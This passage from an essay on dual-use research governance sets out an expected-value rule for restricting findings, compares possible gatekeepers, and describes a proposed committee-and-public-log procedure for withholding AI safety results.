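Real cases often fail at least one of these. The 1939 discovery that fission releases neutrons failed the second, because two laboratories made it within weeks of each other. The H5N1 plan failed the fourth, because nobody set up a channel for sharing the details. In 2016, NSABB reported that attempts to limit unclassified information to those who needed it had so far been unsuccessful.

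A strong case on one condition can make up for a weak one on another. If the harm would be catastrophic, a laboratory might reasonably withhold an entire paper because it couldn't isolate the dangerous part. But the severity of the harm can't make up for failing the second condition completely, because withholding a method that a rival will publish next week protects people for only a week.

The sixth condition matters because people usually think of restriction first. Before vetting readers, a gatekeeper should ask whether it would be enough to leave out one data file, wait three months for a repair, or have DNA suppliers screen for the sequence. A short delay, for example, treats all readers alike, so nobody has to judge their character.

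### A rough decision rule

Several of these conditions can go into a simple formula. Restrict access if

T[(1 − m)H − (1 − r)B] > C

where:

- T is how many years the restriction lasts.
- H is the yearly harm, and B the yearly benefit, of releasing the finding openly.
- m is the share of the harm that remains despite the restriction.
- r is the share of the benefit that the restriction preserves, because approved users still have access.
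- C is the fixed cost of setting the restriction up.

The first term in the brackets is the harm avoided each year, and the second is the benefit lost. Suppose that H is 10, B is 8, m is 0.2 and C is 2, in whatever units the gatekeeper uses. T is 1.43 years, the expected life of a restriction with 200 insiders and a rediscovery rate of 0.5 a year. The answer then depends on r:

| | Most honest users get in (r = 0.7) | Few get in (r = 0.1) |
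|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided each year | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Benefit lost each year | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| Net gain each year | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| Net gain over 1.43 years | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| After the fixed cost of 2 | 6.0 | −0.9 |

The finding is equally dangerous in both columns, but restriction is worthwhile only in the first. With these figures, the gatekeeper has to preserve at least 17.5% of the benefit to break even. Complete secrecy preserves none of it, so it would not be worth its fixed cost however long it lasted.

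The formula also shows what a gatekeeper gives up by admitting fewer people. With 20 insiders instead of 200, the restriction would last 1.92 years, and m might fall to 0.1. The gain before the fixed cost would rise from 8.0 to 12.7 if those 20 could still produce 70% of the benefit, but would fall to 6.5 if they could produce only 30%.

Douglas uses the same kind of reasoning in *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, which imagines a scientist deciding whether to start a project on a flu virus. The project has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5% chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000 people. On average, the vaccine would save 2,500 lives and an attack would kill 5,000 people, so she should not start. If the chance of an attack were below 2.5%, she should start. In practice nobody could distinguish a 2% chance from a 5% chance, so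 a calculation like this is more useful for showing which estimate matters most than for settling the question.

Douglas's real-world version compares several options, including partial publication, and allows for the chance that someone else produces the finding anyway. The formula above accounts for that chance through T.

### What the rule leaves out

Using the formula means treating every number as known, so Douglas recommends using the best available estimates and regarding the answer as only an imperfect guide. He also warns that people tend to overestimate the chance of events they can easily picture, such as a recent attack, and to underestimate how much worse it is when a harm affects a million people rather than a thousand.

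It is also neutral about risk. Suppose that publishing a finding has a 50% chance of doing 100 points of good and, independently, a 50% chance of doing 100 points of harm. The expected value is zero, the same as for withholding it, yet many people would withhold it to avoid the possible harm. A gatekeeper who agreed with them could count harm double. In the table's second column, H would then be 20, the gain before the fixed cost would rise from 1.1 to 12.6, and restriction would become clearly worthwhile. That is a large change to base on an attitude to risk, and officials who already lean towards restricting access could justify almost any restriction this way.

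The rule spreads harm evenly over time, which can hide a lasting gain. Suppose a group would use a finding once, as soon as it learned of it, and do 50 points of harm. Suppose also that a vaccine will be ready in a year. A restriction that lasts the year prevents the attack, but one that fails sooner only postpones it. A restriction with an expected life of 1.43 years has about an even chance of lasting the year, so on average it permanently prevents about 25 points of harm. If nobody is working on the vaccine, the restriction only postpones the harm.

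Harm and benefit also have to be measured in the same units. Health economists can add up years of healthy life, but that total would leave out the privacy people lose to new security measures after an attack. It would also leave out fairness. With an r of 0.7, the formula gives the same answer whether every country loses 30% of the benefit or rich countries lose nothing and poor ones lose nearly everything.

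Rights raise a different difficulty, because many people think they limit what a government may do even when violating them would produce a better overall outcome. Strict scrutiny can set that limit by requiring that a restriction serve a compelling interest and be the least restrictive one that works before anyone weighs its benefits against its harms.

Some philosophers also hold that a scientist is less responsible for harm that she doesn't intend and that another person chooses to cause. If so, she could give misuse less weight than the formula does. A government would find it harder to justify doing the same, since protecting people from attackers is part of its job. The scientist and the government could then reach different conclusions about the same paper even if they agreed on all the facts.

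Nobody could do all this for every manuscript. Douglas suggests simple rules of thumb for ordinary cases and a full assessment for hard ones. He leaves open whether an expert committee or a political body should do the assessing.

### Who should be the gatekeeper?

| Gatekeeper | What it knows | How its motives may distort the decision | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | The work itself, but little about potential attackers | They want credit, which usually means publishing | Colleagues, employers and funders |
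| Laboratories and companies | The work, its uses and often the users | They may publish to attract attention or withhold to stay ahead of rivals | Owners or trustees, and regulators on some matters |
| Journals | The finished paper and the reviewers' opinions | They gain from striking papers | Publishers and readers |
| Independent panels | Science and security, if the members have both backgrounds | They may favour whoever appoints them | Depends on whether they publish reasons and allow appeals |
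| Governments | Secret intelligence about attackers | They fear blame for an attack and may want to hide failures | Voters and courts, if these can find out what happened |

Authors and journals can't always tell whether a paper is dangerous, because the information that would show the danger may be classified. In 2005 NSABB considered the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus and voted unanimously for publication. Donald Kennedy, then editor of *Science*, said that he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it. He may have been right about the paper, but an editor who is willing to overrule security experts needs another source of knowledge about security.

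Governments have that knowledge, but as the H5N1 dispute showed, they may be unable to order changes to a paper. American policies of 2012 and 2017 raised the possibility of moving dangerous projects to agencies that can classify research. That would give the government control, but it would also cut the work off from most of the world's scientists.

An independent panel seems the best of the five for hard cases, since it can combine both kinds of knowledge and need not gain from either decision. But its independence depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss its members. A national panel also isn't accountable to foreign voters, although its decisions may affect foreign patients, which is one of the situations Pierce's questions help identify.

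Several parties can share the work of deciding whether to restrict access. Authors are best placed to notice a danger early. A panel can then estimate the likely harms and benefits, using intelligence from the government. How much risk to accept for a given benefit is a political question, so an elected body could set that standard in advance for the panel to apply. Somebody who took no part in the decision should hear appeals.

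A panel that meets once a month is too slow for a software flaw that attackers may find next week. For such cases, the panel could write general rules, let laboratories apply them, and check a sample of their decisions afterwards.

### A procedure for withheld AI safety results

In AI safety, withholding a result can hide a developer's failures as well as protect the public. A study showing how to get past a model's safeguards is both evidence that they are weak and a guide to defeating them. If the developer keeps the study private, outsiders can't check the developer's safety claims. In 2026, Navaie proposed a procedure that would allow such restrictions but require a public record of each one.

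A committee would consider every restriction. Its minimum membership is the scientist leading the study, a safety reviewer who did not work on it, and an outside expert on the subject. The committee completes and signs a form in five parts:

1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
2. How plausible and how severe the harm is.
3. Whether redaction, combining the data into totals, or controlled access would reduce the danger.
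4. Which level of disclosure applies: full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, or delayed release.
5. A date or condition for reconsidering the decision.

A missing part of the request is itself a reason to refuse the restriction. For each approved restriction, a public log records the level of disclosure, the review date, the categories of material withheld and the names of the people who signed. Anyone may object that the restriction is too broad, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the review date has passed. A new committee then reviews the case, and at least half of its members must have taken no part in the first decision.

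The form makes it harder to pass off a commercial secret as a safety measure, because the company has to describe a plausible attacker and people have to sign the description. Giving vetted outsiders access also lets them check the result, which rarely happens even with published safety research. In a pilot study of ten AI alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent test of its main claim, although only one person coded the papers, and with so few of them the true share could be as high as 28%.

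The committee's independence is limited. When the necessary knowledge is proprietary, a company's own safety team can replace the outside expert. Claims that a method reduces catastrophic risks still require an outside reviewer, and claims that people will use to justify releasing a system or making policy require a standing committee that keeps minutes. For other research, all three members could work for the same company.

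These requirements get stricter as more depends on the claim, however dangerous the withheld material is. An early, speculative idea would qualify for the lightest review even if it were the most hazardous thing a laboratory produced all year. A laboratory that adopted the procedure could fix this by also sending cases to the standing committee when the possible harm is severe.

The committee's voting rule would also matter a lot. If all three members had to sign, any one of them could block a restriction, which would bring back the unilateralist's curse. If each member had a 5% chance of error, the committee would wrongly reject a needed restriction 14% of the time, compared with less than 1% if two signatures were enough.

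The public log also has a drawback, because an entry shows rivals and attackers that a laboratory has found something worth hiding, much as the missing physics papers alerted Flyorov. Vague categories would reveal less, but they would also give critics little to challenge. Navaie's own trial, which scored eight published papers against the wider code of research practice, did not test how a committee would choose between vague and specific entries.
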